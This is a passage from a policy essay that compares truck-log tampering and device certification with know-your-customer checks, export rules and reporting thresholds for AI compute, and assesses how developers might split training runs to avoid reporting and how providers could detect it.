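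Selling one product under several brands is often legitimate, since a firm that builds a good ELD may prefer to leave the marketing to others. Ohr said the figure does not mean that 75 percent of carriers cheat. The major brands, which supply the largest carriers and many small ones, were "on the level", according to Overdrive's summary of Ohr's view. In the 75 percent figure, a device with very few users also counts as much as one with many thousands. FMCSA was still trying to work out from inspection data how many carriers used the white-label products.

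It is hard to think of a good reason to register the same device 100 times. Ben Wilkens, NMFTA's cybersecurity director, argues in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (2026) that revoking individual devices does not solve the problem if dozens of related products run on the same software. Suppose FMCSA needs three months to investigate a device and a supplier has 50 copies registered. Investigating and removing them one at a time would take the agency more than 12 years, and the supplier could register new copies in the meantime.

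After a crash that killed five people near Terrell, Texas, the NTSB found that the truck driver had been on duty for almost 48 hours. FMCSA later revoked the truck's ELD, but the supplier had another device on the register when Overdrive reported on the case. Extra Mile International, a fleet of about 200 trucks, changed devices several times as FMCSA revoked them. In court documents, drivers accuse the company of widespread cheating.

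Ohr wants FMCSA to revoke every copy once it finds that one allows cheating. That would be much faster, but it could punish honest resellers. A fault in the shared software affects every copy, but if one reseller's staff edit logs on request, another reseller with the same software may have done nothing wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to investigate all the copies together as soon as one fails.

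### Do carriers that tamper crash more often?

In December 2026 CVSA published a study of carriers that officers had cited for tampering. It used US data from International Roadcheck, an inspection campaign held on 12–14 May 2026, and two years of crash and inspection records. The cited carriers had an estimated crash rate 55.7 percent higher than that of other carriers (Lockridge, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*, 2026). Inspectors ordered 7.31 percent of the cited carriers' drivers off the road, compared with 3.42 percent at other carriers (FleetOwner, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations*, 2026).

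CVSA cautions that these are associations. Tampering could cause crashes, since a driver who has worked for 19 hours is dangerously tired. But carriers willing to falsify logs may also hire worse drivers and neglect their trucks' brakes. The cited carriers' trucks failed inspections more often, which suggests that the carriers had wider problems. However, trucks that run such long hours also wear out faster.

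These wider problems alone could create a large gap in crash rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that well-run carriers have 1 crash per million miles and badly run carriers have 2, whether or not they tamper. If 70 percent of the cited carriers are badly run but only 10 percent of the others are, the cited carriers average 1.7 crashes per million miles and the others 1.1. The cited carriers' rate is then about 55 percent higher, even though tampering has no effect on crashes.

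Carrier size could produce a similar pattern. A National Academies report on truck drivers' pay and working conditions cites substantial evidence that larger carriers comply better with safety rules. If tampering happens mostly at small carriers, some of the gap may be due to the difference between small and large firms.

Crash rates per truck also depend on mileage. A driver who works 90 hours a week instead of 60 is on duty 50 percent longer, so the crash rate per truck could rise by about half with no increase in risk per mile. Tampering would have contributed to those extra crashes by allowing the longer hours, but an honest carrier hauling the same freight might have had just as many.

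Another weakness is that the researchers looked back over two years of crashes, some of which probably happened before the carrier began to tamper. The figures for drivers ordered off the road are also partly circular, because tampering has itself been a reason for such an order since 1 April 2026. A carrier with a tampering citation is therefore more likely to have one of these orders on its record.

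Inspectors also catch tampering unevenly. Oregon put 283 drivers out of service for it between 1 April and 17 May 2026, while inspectors in New Hampshire admitted to being "behind the curve", according to Overdrive's *Oregon DOT puts 283 ELD cheats out-of-service*. An officer may search a log more thoroughly after noticing bad brakes, which would make tampering and poor safety appear more closely linked than they are. Undetected tampering makes the link look weaker, because it puts dangerous carriers in the comparison group.

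The study is still useful for enforcement, because if carriers caught tampering crash more often for any reason, inspectors have good grounds to check their trucks first. But FMCSA can't use it to estimate how many crashes better ELDs would prevent. A stronger test would track crashes per mile at carriers that lost a fraudulent device and did not replace it with another fraudulent one, and compare the change with that at similar carriers.

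### New checks on devices and logs

FMCSA tightened its vetting of logging devices in December 2025. Staff now check the supplier's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with the lists of active and revoked products. They can approve the application, deny it, ask for more information or review it further. In a statement carried by CDLLife, the agency said that the old system had made it easier to re-register revoked devices and that the new process "closes this loophole".

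That was too confident, because although the comparison should catch a supplier that resubmits the same specifications and pictures, a more careful one could change them. Wiseman describes FMCSA's role as procedural rather than technical, because the agency still does not test devices independently. Its administrator, Derek Barrs, has promised to end self-certification. The government had planned to propose changes to the ELD rules in May 2026, but suppliers were still certifying their own devices in November.

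The American Trucking Associations (ATA), a national trade group for carriers, published its own plan that month. The plan makes six recommendations, and ATA thinks FMCSA could carry out three of them fairly quickly without new regulations (Lockridge, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, 2026). The main proposal is for independent bodies to certify ELDs, as in Canada. ATA also wants continuing reviews after certification (FleetOwner, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, 2026). CVSA also supports outside certification and has sought legislation to require it.

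Transport Canada's *Questions and Answers on Electronic Logging Devices (ELDs)* explains that two accredited bodies test each device against the technical standard. Ohr says Canada doesn't have the same problem with copied devices. That is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because Canada's market is smaller and full enforcement began there only in early 2023. No study seems to compare how often carriers tamper in the two countries.

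A certification laboratory can test whether the software keeps original entries, but not whether the supplier's staff will alter them later if a customer phones to ask. A supplier could also submit an honest version for testing and sell a different one. Continuing reviews would help, especially if reviewers bought devices anonymously and compared the devices' logs with an independent record of the trucks' movements.

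Another objection to testing is its cost. Kevin Grove, ATA's director of safety and technology policy, hopes that more scrutiny at the start will create "a barrier to entry for bad actors". But testing fees would also be a barrier to small honest suppliers, and carriers would probably pay some of the cost through higher prices. Given how much a carrier can gain from false logs, a modest fee might deter an honest newcomer more than a fraudulent one, so the test itself has to keep fraudulent suppliers out.

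After the Triton case, the NTSB made a narrower proposal that suppliers keep an audit log of who changed a driver's login, licence number or place on the list of active drivers, and when. This would make ghost drivers easier to find. But a supplier willing to alter driving records might alter the audit log too, so the log would be much more reliable if someone else held a copy.

CVSA's new roadside criteria took effect on 1 April 2026. If an inspector finds a false entry but can work out when the driver really drove, a driver within the limits gets a citation and may continue, while a driver over the limits must rest until legally able to drive again. If someone has altered the log so thoroughly that the inspector can't establish the real hours, the driver must stop for 10 hours.

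Drivers with no ELD at all are also ordered off the road for ten hours. The order keeps a tired driver from driving, but a carrier that gains many illegal hours every week loses little from it unless prosecutors or FMCSA take further action. It also falls on the driver, who may have had little choice about taking part. Some places treat tampering as a crime, which can lead to much larger penalties.

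Detection is also slow. Disbrow says tampered logs "usually look perfect", and the extra checks needed to expose them can delay reputable carriers. *How troopers tackle remote ELD manipulation, 'chameleon' operations* (Dills, 2026) reports that Tennessee inspectors have even seen logs change while the truck was at the inspection site. An officer could detect such changes by saving a copy of the log at the start and comparing it with a later one, but this would miss changes the supplier made the night before.

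### Pay, waiting and pressure from dispatchers

Karen Levy's *Data Driven* (2022) helps explain why there is a market for false logs. Levy spent years interviewing truckers at truck stops, meeting regulators and managers, and attending industry events. Many of the drivers had chosen trucking for its independence and disliked being monitored by a device. Officers also tended to inspect electronic logs less thoroughly than paper ones, so a convincing false record was more likely to pass.

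Employers found other uses for the data. In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, Levy explains that the ELD is often one part of a larger management system that tracks speed, fuel use and routes. Once the law required carriers to buy a device, it made sense to collect more data with it. Regulators expected this and included such systems in some of their cost-benefit calculations.

Ari Waldman's review of the book in Jotwell describes managers messaging a sleeping trucker over 90 minutes one afternoon, sometimes a minute apart, to ask why the truck wasn't moving and point out that the driver still had hours left. When the trucker replied that there was a bad storm, the managers answered with a forecast of light rain. The hours rules set a maximum, but a dispatcher who can see the remaining time may treat it as time the driver ought to use. A driver who is tired in the fourth hour is then less free to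 stop.

Levy mainly criticises the mandate for leaving the economic causes of fatigue in place, above all pay by the mile and unpaid waiting at warehouses. Levy would have preferred the government to address these rather than add surveillance. The speed model supports the argument about pay by the mile, and paying drivers for waiting would remove a common reason to record that time as rest.

Levy goes further than the evidence allows in attributing higher crash numbers to drivers making up lost time, because the 2018 freight boom could explain some of the increase. Levy also argues that surveillance pushes out veteran drivers, who tend to have the best safety records, and leaves more jobs for inexperienced ones. This selection effect would be harmful, but the article gives no figures for its size.

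Better pay would probably reduce falsification by drivers more than by carriers. Even if a carrier pays its drivers by the hour, its customers may still pay it by the load or mile, so it can earn more by running a truck for 90 hours a week. It would have less incentive to do so if it had to pay drivers for every hour and could charge warehouses for delays. But a carrier that can erase driving time might also erase hours it owes its drivers, so fair pay would depend on accurate records.

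## Which rules on AI compute customers are in force?

As of December 2026, no general US or EU law requires compute providers to identify their large customers and record how much compute each one uses. The closest is a US export rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires data centres abroad to find out whether their customers belong to companies from China and certain other countries. The EU AI Act and a Californian law set compute thresholds, but they place duties on AI developers, not on the companies that rent out the chips. The fullest account of how customer checks might work therefore comes from proposals.

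### Checking customers as banks do

Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out AI chips. The checks would cover only customers that used about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the time. One of those models, GPT-4, cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met the threshold. The scheme left out smaller models, including some that could help with chemical weapons or hacking, because checking everyone would burden the industry and make the useful information harder to find.

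The provider would record the customer's legal name, proof of incorporation, tax number, directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also record dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers, and check them against government registers. A beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

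Reaching the threshold would trigger this identity check but not, by itself, a report to the government. The provider would file a report if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Warning signs might include being on a US sanctions list, having owners with strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more compute than the leading models need.

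A provider can use a customer's bills to work out how many operations the customer has run so far. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and works at 40 percent of capacity performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, a customer would reach it after about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 5,000 chips. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which this customer would trigger around days 29 and 46. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the identity check, the provider would cut off its access.

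A customer's total compute use would usually overstate the size of any one model, because developers also run experiments on the chips they rent. According to Egan and Heim, a developer might use two to four times as much compute as the final training run needs. They expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. But they were describing customers who don't yet have a reason to stay just under a threshold, or to split their work as some bank customers split cash deposits.

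### Four roles for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving compute providers a larger part in regulation, with four roles. A provider would secure its data centres against theft of customers' models, keep records of who its customers are and how much compute they use, verify what customers tell it or the government, and restrict access for customers who break the rules.

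Verifying a customer's claims takes active work, unlike record keeping, which is mostly passive. Suppose a developer says it used its chips to train several small models, none of them large enough to report. A provider that only kept records would store the bills, but one that verified claims would compare the developer's account with the pattern of use and ask questions if the two didn't match. Reporting to the government is separate from both, since the provider might hold most records until a regulator asks for them, much as carriers hold fuel receipts and dispatch records.

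The roles differ in difficulty. Heim and colleagues judged record keeping highly feasible because providers already collect the data to bill customers, prevent fraud and keep their machines running. Closing a customer's account is also easy. Providers cannot currently shut down a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Existing security can probably stop opportunistic thieves but not government hackers.

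Without reading any code, a provider can measure the following:

| Measurement | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, by supplying false details |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Total compute and the likely kind of work | Hardly at all |
| Power use and data traffic between machines | Kind of work and amount of compute | Yes, but the work would probably run more slowly |
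| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Yes, but the work would probably run more slowly |

Providers also meter the data entering and leaving the data centre. This helps distinguish a training run, which has little outside traffic, from a service that answers users.

Software trained on such measurements identified the type of AI model running on a cluster with 95 percent accuracy in research that Heim and colleagues cite. Even at that accuracy, most flags could be wrong, because frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large workloads, 10 of which are training a frontier model. If the software is right 95 percent of the time for both kinds, it will catch nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other workloads. Real accuracy could easily be lower, because the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves and had no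 reason to disguise them. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended asking customers to declare their workloads and following up the doubtful cases.

These measurements do not show what data a model was trained on or whether its developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Some newer chips have protected areas that might eventually let a customer prove one such fact without revealing anything else. This technique is called confidential computing, and developers had not fully tested it for this purpose when Heim and colleagues wrote.

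### US orders and a proposed rule on cloud customers

The US government first planned identity checks for cloud customers to fight hacking. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify and record the identities of foreign account holders. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required providers to report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required AI developers in the United States to report their own large training runs, and owners of computing clusters to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough connections between machines.

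The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 to carry out the parts of both orders that dealt with foreign customers. It would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify customers and their beneficial owners, and to report large training runs. The proposal covered every foreign cloud customer, however little compute it used, so it went much further than Egan and Heim's scheme. Heim and colleagues note that critics thought this broad version would do little against hackers while harming privacy and making US providers less competitive.

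Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule under it, so a general duty to identify foreign cloud customers is still a proposal nearly six years later.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The government never enforced it and formally scrapped it in November 2026.

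### The export rule of November 2026

The rule now in force is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. Before this rule, US law limited which chips Chinese companies could buy but generally let them rent the same chips in another country. The bureau concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

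Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre starts to serve such customers later, its owner or operator must get a licence then. Owners and operators of data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

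To comply, data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This is a narrow know-your-customer check, meant mainly to establish whether a customer belongs to a company from a restricted country. It does not cover what the customer is building or whether the customer has tested its models for safety.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as roughly 15,800 units. The threshold equals about 760 H100s.

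This is small by the standards of AI training. At 40 percent of capacity, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and need more than a year to reach 10²⁵. The export rule counts the capacity available at one time, whereas the developer thresholds count operations over an entire training run. A data centre could therefore rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies for three years and stay below the export threshold, although the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

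The rule counts data centres that share work across a network as a single data centre. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users. A provider that can't read its customers' code may struggle to confirm that a customer is running such a system.

Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the government receives monthly reports.

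The rule is already binding, but it is an "interim final" rule, so the bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may change it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule counts linked data centres together. The firm also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deals "contestable". The rule appears to have a large gap, because the licence requirement depends on an export or a transfer abroad. It doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre inside the United States.

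### Bills and licence conditions

The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap. It would let the government extend export controls to remote access when the use of an item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still arguing for it in June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and there is no sign that the Senate has passed it. The Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority but would not itself set up identity checks.

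The Cloud Security Act, introduced on 26 June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. That would help find smuggled chips, but an unapproved customer could still be using a chip in its approved location. Neither bill appears to have become law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

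Some export licences already include customer checks. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China case by case. The buyer must have procedures to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. US officials would find it hard to audit those procedures inside a Chinese data centre.

### Thresholds for AI developers

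The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

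The EU threshold is a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt from the extra duties. The Commission can also impose those duties on a capable model that used less compute. In its guidelines, the Commission uses a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers of these smaller models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documents and publishing a summary of the training data.

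California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and will place similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

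None of these laws requires a compute provider to confirm the developer's total. The developer adds up its own operations, much as a truck driver used to fill in a paper log, although regulators can ask for evidence. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

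Some AI companies have introduced checks voluntarily. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required some business customers to verify their organisation with a government identity document before using certain advanced models. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse service to companies with majority owners in countries such as China. Both checks apply to customers of finished models, so they don't affect a developer that rents chips to train its own.

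### The case for customer checks

Export controls on chips are blunt, because a government can't take a chip back after the sale or control how its owner uses it. By contrast, a provider can reduce or cut off rented compute at any time. Egan and Heim therefore preferred monitored access to a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They feared that a ban would take business away from US companies and encourage China to rely on its own chips.

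Customer checks would also give regulators a second source of information on compute use. Regulators could compare a developer's bills with the training compute it reported to see whether it had understated the amount, and investigators could trace a harmful model back to whoever rented the chips. Providers already hold most of the records, and few customers use enough compute to need checking.

The argument is weaker for companies that own their data centres, as several leading AI developers do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company uses internally. But the company would then be keeping records on itself, which has some of the weaknesses of self-certification for ELDs. An outside auditor would be more convincing.

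### Privacy, cost and foreign customers

Heim and colleagues point out that the proposed checks concern a small number of large companies, and that data protection law mostly protects individuals. This only partly answers the privacy concern, because Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses and birth dates of directors and owners. Usage records can also be commercially sensitive. Anyone who saw that a developer had kept 30,000 chips busy for three months could guess the size of its next model, and some compute providers build competing models themselves.

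The cost of customer checks depends mainly on how many customers the rules cover. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim cite this figure as a warning, but they expected compute checks to cost far less because only a few wealthy customers and providers would be involved. That is plausible for a rule with a high threshold, but not for one like the rule proposed in January 2024, which covered every foreign customer.

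Even a high threshold will cover more developers over time if it stays fixed. Egan and Heim expected training compute to double every six to 12 months. At that rate, a developer that now uses a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 1.7 to 3.3 years. Raising the threshold would keep costs down, but the models below it would become more capable as training methods improve. For this reason, they wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

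The rules would also cost money to enforce. US regulators hardly enforced bank reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks filed far more reports, but customers also became more evasive. If little evasion is visible in the first years of a compute rule, that might therefore mean only that nobody is enforcing it.

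Foreign customers worry instead that a US provider might pass information about them to the US government. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might choose providers in countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues thought the checks might also make it harder for US providers to sell to foreign governments. Both papers recommended common international standards. The November rule went ahead without such standards, and it is too new to show whether customers will leave.

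The main measures in force, with Egan and Heim's proposal for comparison, are:

| Who is monitored | By whom | What they record | What they do not record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of overseas data centres that use advanced US chips | Data centres and chip exporters, under the US export rule | Ownership, headquarters and computing capacity supplied to companies from restricted countries | Code, training data and safety tests |
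| Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | The developers themselves, under the EU AI Act | Training compute, tests, risks and serious incidents | A compute provider's independent count |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The developers themselves, under California's SB 53 | Safety information about new models and critical incidents | A compute provider's independent count |
| Some business users of OpenAI's models | OpenAI, voluntarily | Identity documents | Compute rented from other companies |
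| Customers who rent enough compute to train a leading model (proposal only) | Compute providers, under Egan and Heim's scheme | Identity, owners, stated purpose and total compute | Code, training data and smaller customers |

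## Would developers split workloads to avoid reporting thresholds?

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in one day, so some customers make several smaller deposits instead, which is called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a large training run into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. Splitting a run this way is the closest match in AI to falsifying a truck log, because the activity continues and only its record changes. Triton Logistics credited some of a driver's hours to a co-driver who didn't exist, and a developer could credit some of a training run to a second customer.

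### Cash deposits below $10,000

Structuring, which means keeping transactions small enough to avoid a reporting requirement, is a crime in the United States even when the money was legally obtained. *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged*, from the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, describes a defendant who made transactions of $5,000 to nearly $10,000 at different bank branches over several weeks. The jury convicted the defendant on the basis of two transactions on a single day. In another FinCEN case, a customer handed a teller two stacks of $10,000, then took $100 back from each when the teller began to fill in the report.

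Few people who split transactions to avoid a bank's report, which is called structuring, make their purpose obvious. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew both that the bank had a duty to report and that structuring was illegal. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, this disrupted pending cases because investigators generally had no evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still show that the customer meant to avoid the report. Intent would be harder to prove with compute, because developers often have innocent reasons to divide their work, such as a shortage of chips at one provider.

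Nobody has a reliable count of how many bank customers structure their deposits to avoid reporting. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page from a research centre that tracks federal prosecutions, listed four convictions for fiscal year 2026 by July. That number depends on which cases prosecutors pursue, and careful structuring is hard to detect because the deposits look like a small shop's takings. Banking therefore provides good evidence that thresholds lead to structuring, but poor evidence of how often it happens.

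### Adding up the parts

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three forms of compute structuring. A developer could run the parts of a workload one after another, each continuing from the partly trained model the previous part produced. It could run them at the same time through different accounts or providers and regularly combine the results. Or it could disguise training as another kind of work.

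In their detection method, each provider first classifies its customers' workloads. If a customer declares that a workload is training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, it compares three measurements with set limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A workload that reaches all three limits counts as "training", one that reaches only one or two counts as "potentially training", and one that reaches none counts as "non-training". The limit for total operations is deliberately low. For a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴, so the provider would notice part of a split workload even if that part used only a hundredth of the reportable amount.

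The next step gathers one customer's flagged workloads across all providers. It adds up the operations of workloads that ran one after another, of workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and of combinations of the two. If any total reaches the reporting threshold, the method marks the customer for inspection.

Suppose a developer splits a training run into ten workloads of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations each. Each workload would keep 10,000 chips like those in the earlier examples busy for about 35 days. Each uses only 12 percent of a 10²⁶ threshold, so a provider that considered them separately would report none of them. Together they come to

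10 × 1.2 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶

which is 20 percent above the threshold. The running total is 9.6 × 10²⁵ after eight workloads and passes the threshold during the ninth.

The method would probably flag this developer much sooner, because it also checks speed. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They would set the speed limit low enough that training a leading model without exceeding it would take at least three years. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 2,600 of the chips in the example. The developer is using 10,000, so its first workload would trigger an inspection.

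Seferis and Fist consider a three-year delay "effectively safe" because the leading models would have moved on by then. This is reasonable if the danger comes from having the most capable model. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon could still do so three years later, although society would have had more time to prepare.

A high total is also only a reason to investigate further, because the method does not check whether one workload continued from another. A developer that trained ten unrelated models in a row would reach the same 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. To rule this out, an inspector would have to ask for the developer's training records, much as a roadside officer asks for fuel receipts.

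### Telling training from other work

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection of split workloads is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They base this conclusion on reasoning about the ways a developer might split its work. They did not test the method on real cloud data or measure how many split runs it would miss.

One of the better arguments is that disguising a workload can only add computation. A developer can run fake activity alongside training, but the training still needs the same number of operations, so the provider's total count can't fall.

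*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that the defence fails if customers can disguise training so well that providers cannot recognise it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had already listed reliable classification as an unsolved problem. The objection is only partly right, because the method does not need to recognise training with certainty. A large workload that looks like something else still counts as "potentially training", but the method would then also flag many workloads that are not training.

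There could be many false alarms. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s. That is enough for roughly 6,000 groups of 2,600 chips, many of which would be used to answer users' questions rather than to train models. Seferis and Fist think unnecessary inspections would cost little because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, but their speed limit would cover many companies that can't.

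More accurate classification would reduce this burden. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre's electricity use and tried to detect training that its operator had declared to be something else. When the operator didn't try to hide it, their method caught at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They also tested eight ways of hiding training. Only one evaded the method in short observations, and a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of those runs. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. These results suggest that disguise would be expensive, but the simulations covered one facility at a time, so they don't test whether anyone could link parts of a workload split across providers.

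### When one developer looks like ten customers

Using a false identity is a much easier way to evade the method, because it adds up workloads by customer. If the developer in the example registers ten companies, the provider sees ten customers with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations each, none of them near the threshold. The speed limit would still catch companies of that size, but a developer with enough front companies could keep each one below it. KYC checks would have to establish that the same people controlled them all.

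*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a single actor may be coordinating many separate cloud customers. Heim and colleagues warn that AI makes fake identity documents easier to produce. FMCSA has the same problem with carriers that register again under a relative's name. Compute providers have an advantage over FMCSA because few of their customers rent thousands of chips. For those few, Heim and colleagues suggest the kind of checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners.

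Even if a developer used a false identity to split a workload, parts running at the same time would have to exchange data, and a provider could notice heavy traffic between two supposedly unrelated customers. A regulator could therefore link workloads by their traffic as well as by customer. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think that monitoring data volumes and internet addresses might work, but would be hard unless providers shared information.

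Seferis and Fist assume that providers share customer data, either with each other or with a central regulator. They admit this is still mostly a proposal. To protect privacy, providers could report an identifier instead of the customer's name, but they would all have to use the same identifier for the same customer, or the regulator could not add up the parts of a split workload. Sharing customer data could also raise problems under competition law, since the providers are rivals.

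They also assume that fewer than ten providers can train a leading model, which would make sharing easier to organise. But a tenth of a training run needs only a tenth of the chips. Because the 10,000 chips in the example are less than 0.1 percent of the world's stock, well over ten providers could probably host one part. A reporting scheme limited to the largest providers would miss any parts hosted by smaller ones.

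### Training whose parts barely communicate

Seferis and Fist identify only one technical failure, which is training whose parts run at the same time but exchange almost no data. In ordinary training, the copies of a model compare their progress after every batch of text, each time exchanging about as much data as the model itself contains. Newer methods let each copy work alone for much longer, which can cut communication by a factor of about 500. Seferis and Fist argue that a provider would still notice the remaining communication, because a training run normally exchanges very little data with the outside world.

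They also expect the exchanges to be regular, which would make them easier to recognise. Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful because developers could probably mask the pattern. They conclude that these methods make splitting a run across providers significantly more feasible, while work on KYC checks and workload monitoring has been too slow to keep up.

A developer could reduce communication further by training specialised parts of a model separately and joining them at the end. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies this to the later stages of training, starting from an existing model. As of March 2026, the largest collaborative run over ordinary internet connections, *Covenant-72B* (2026), had used about 5 × 10²³ operations, or 1/200 of a 10²⁶-operation threshold.

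### Would splitting a run take more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues give a practical reason to expect little workload splitting. A new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above what current models use, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers to keep each part below it. It would be difficult to find that many providers with enough chips, and even harder to do so unnoticed.

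This is persuasive for a run ten times larger than the threshold, but a run only slightly above it needs far fewer parts. The developer in the example could divide its 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations into two workloads of 6 × 10²⁵ and use just two providers:

| Size of training run | Fewest equal parts below 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 |
| 10²⁷ | 11 |

If the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, frontier companies will find it harder every year to stay below it by splitting runs. Smaller developers will reach the threshold for the first time, and they could avoid it by splitting a run into two or three parts. These developers matter less if the regulator cares mainly about the most capable models than if it chose the threshold because models above it can do serious harm.

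The argument also depends on each provider recognising its own customers. A developer with 11 convincing false identities could rent all the compute from one provider. The developer could also run the parts one after another, so it wouldn't need 11 large clusters at once.

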